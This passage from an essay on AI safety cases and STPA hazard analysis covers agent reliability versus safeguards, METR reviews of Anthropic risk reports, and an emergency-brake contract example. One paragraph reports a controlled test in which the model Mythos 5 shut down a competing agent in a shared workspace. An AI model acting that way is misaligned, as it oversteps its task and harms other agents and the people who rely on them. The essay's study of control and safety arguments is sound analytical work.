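If the model gets 90% of steps right, the risk is about one in 7,800. If it gets 99% right, the risk is about one in 66, more than 100 times higher, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are just as good. To bring the risk back to its original level, the safeguards could miss only about one attempt in 235. These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents can retry failed steps. But they show that engineers who make an agent more reliable can weaken the case for its safety, even if they change nothing that a safety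 team would consider its responsibility.

*Safety Cases* (2024) anticipated this problem. It distinguishes arguments that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe from arguments that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could cause one. As systems become more capable, developers have to rely less on the first kind and more on the others. The paper also rated 16 more specific arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about safeguards and alignment training may therefore matter more for future models than their agreement about the risk in July.

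The time available is also shrinking. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A safety margin that once would have lasted a year might now last six months. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and the review of its misalignment section appeared 97 days later. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

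ITmedia reported that Anthropic also raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment, from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In one controlled test where several agents shared a workspace, its model Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent.

One remedy is to give the argument an expiry condition. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report applied to future models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A developer could state that its argument lapses once a model passes a certain share of dangerous-skill tests. This works only if the tests reveal what the model can do. Anthropic accepts in its August report that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

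### Objections to starting from the whole system

Analysing a whole system takes time from people who understand it, and they are usually busy. Google's experience suggests that the time needed can be modest. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and finding these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, and a car or a nuclear plant may need much more work than an online service. Engineers can start with the worst losses and stop there if money runs out, but they then have to accept that they haven't examined the rest.

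The results also depend on the analysts. The NRC staff thought the quality of an STPA depended on the team's competence, but they had no criteria for judging that competence or for deciding whether a finished analysis was good enough. Proper training takes about 80 hours, and Thomas also recommends an experienced facilitator. He found small teams with varied backgrounds could reach consistent results, which is encouraging, but this was in workshops where the same expert was available to answer questions. Fault trees and FMEA also depend on the people who do them, but regulators have had decades to learn how to recognize bad ones.

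The staff worried most about applications in which a company proposes a protection system without diverse back-ups and defends this mainly by claiming that STPA identified every significant hazard. If the analysis had missed one, nothing else would protect against it. The staff wanted at least as much assurance as the existing rules provide, plus a margin for their inexperience with the method. This seems right, because STPA can show where a back-up is needed, but nobody can prove the analysis complete, so it is a poor reason to remove a back-up.

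STPA has no agreed stopping point. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, offers a partial solution. It describes each unsafe command by its controller, the command itself, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. An analyst can then list the relevant features of the context and check every combination.

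For the emergency brake, the object ahead might be a person, a vehicle, something harmless or nothing. There may or may not be a vehicle close behind, the road may be wet or dry, and the driver may or may not be pressing the accelerator. This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 situations, or 64 cases to check if the controller can either brake or not brake in each. A team or a program can check all 64 and show that it has done so. But this proves the list complete only for those four features, and nobody can be sure that there are no others to include. Adding ice on the camera as a fifth, for example, would double the number of cases to 128.

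Wang and Wagner (2018) address another concern, that repeating the analysis after every software update is impractical. They argue that STPA suits frequent changes better than fault trees and FMEA do, because engineers can begin with a rough design, whereas the older methods need a detailed and stable one. Retraining a camera model does not change the control structure, so engineers need to reconsider only the scenarios that involve the camera. This argument is weaker for AI agents. If a company lets its agent make payments, the agent has a new command, and engineers have to work through all the ways that command could be unsafe. A retrained model may also behave in ways that nobody considered in the first analysis, as happened with emergent misalignment.

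Finally, STPA doesn't produce failure rates. Nuclear regulators ask what can go wrong, what the consequences would be and how likely it is, and STPA mainly helps with the first two questions. Leveson's supporters can answer that a made-up probability for a design mistake is worse than none. But a car maker that can afford a rear sensor or a better camera, but not both, still has to choose, and it can't tell from a list of scenarios which would prevent more injuries.

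### Using the system analysis to write the contracts

Many of these objections apply to STPA used on its own, but engineers can combine it with other methods. After EPRI's comparison, Sandia National Laboratories worked with EPRI on HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees. STPA finds unsafe commands, including those that involve no broken part, and the fault trees show how these commands could combine with equipment failures to cause an accident. Engineers can add probabilities where failure data exist. Other nuclear researchers have adapted STPA to look for common causes that would defeat several redundant channels at once.

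The work on the whole safety case can be divided in the same way. The system analysis determines what each contract must contain, and the suppliers provide evidence that their parts meet the contracts.

| Requirement from the analysis of the whole car | Who provides the evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise people in time and rarely mistake them for harmless objects, including in rain and glare | Camera supplier | Robustness tests in each condition |
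| Detect any vehicle close behind | Radar supplier | Tests of range and failure rates |
| Limit braking for harmless objects when a vehicle is close behind | Controller developer | Tests, or a proof that the program follows the rule |
| Slow the car by 7 m/s² on command | Brake supplier | Reliability data from tests and earlier cars |
| Make sure the driver notices when the system is off | Car maker | Trials with drivers |

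The suppliers can work separately because someone has already thought about the car as a whole. The car maker still has to test the assembled car and watch how it performs on the road.

Those observations can show that a contract itself was wrong. The limit of 3.2 m/s² was based on the assumption that a driver following the car reacts in 1.5 seconds. If crash reports showed that two seconds was more realistic, the limit would fall to 2.5 m/s². The car maker would have to rewrite the controller's contract, even though every supplier had delivered what it promised.
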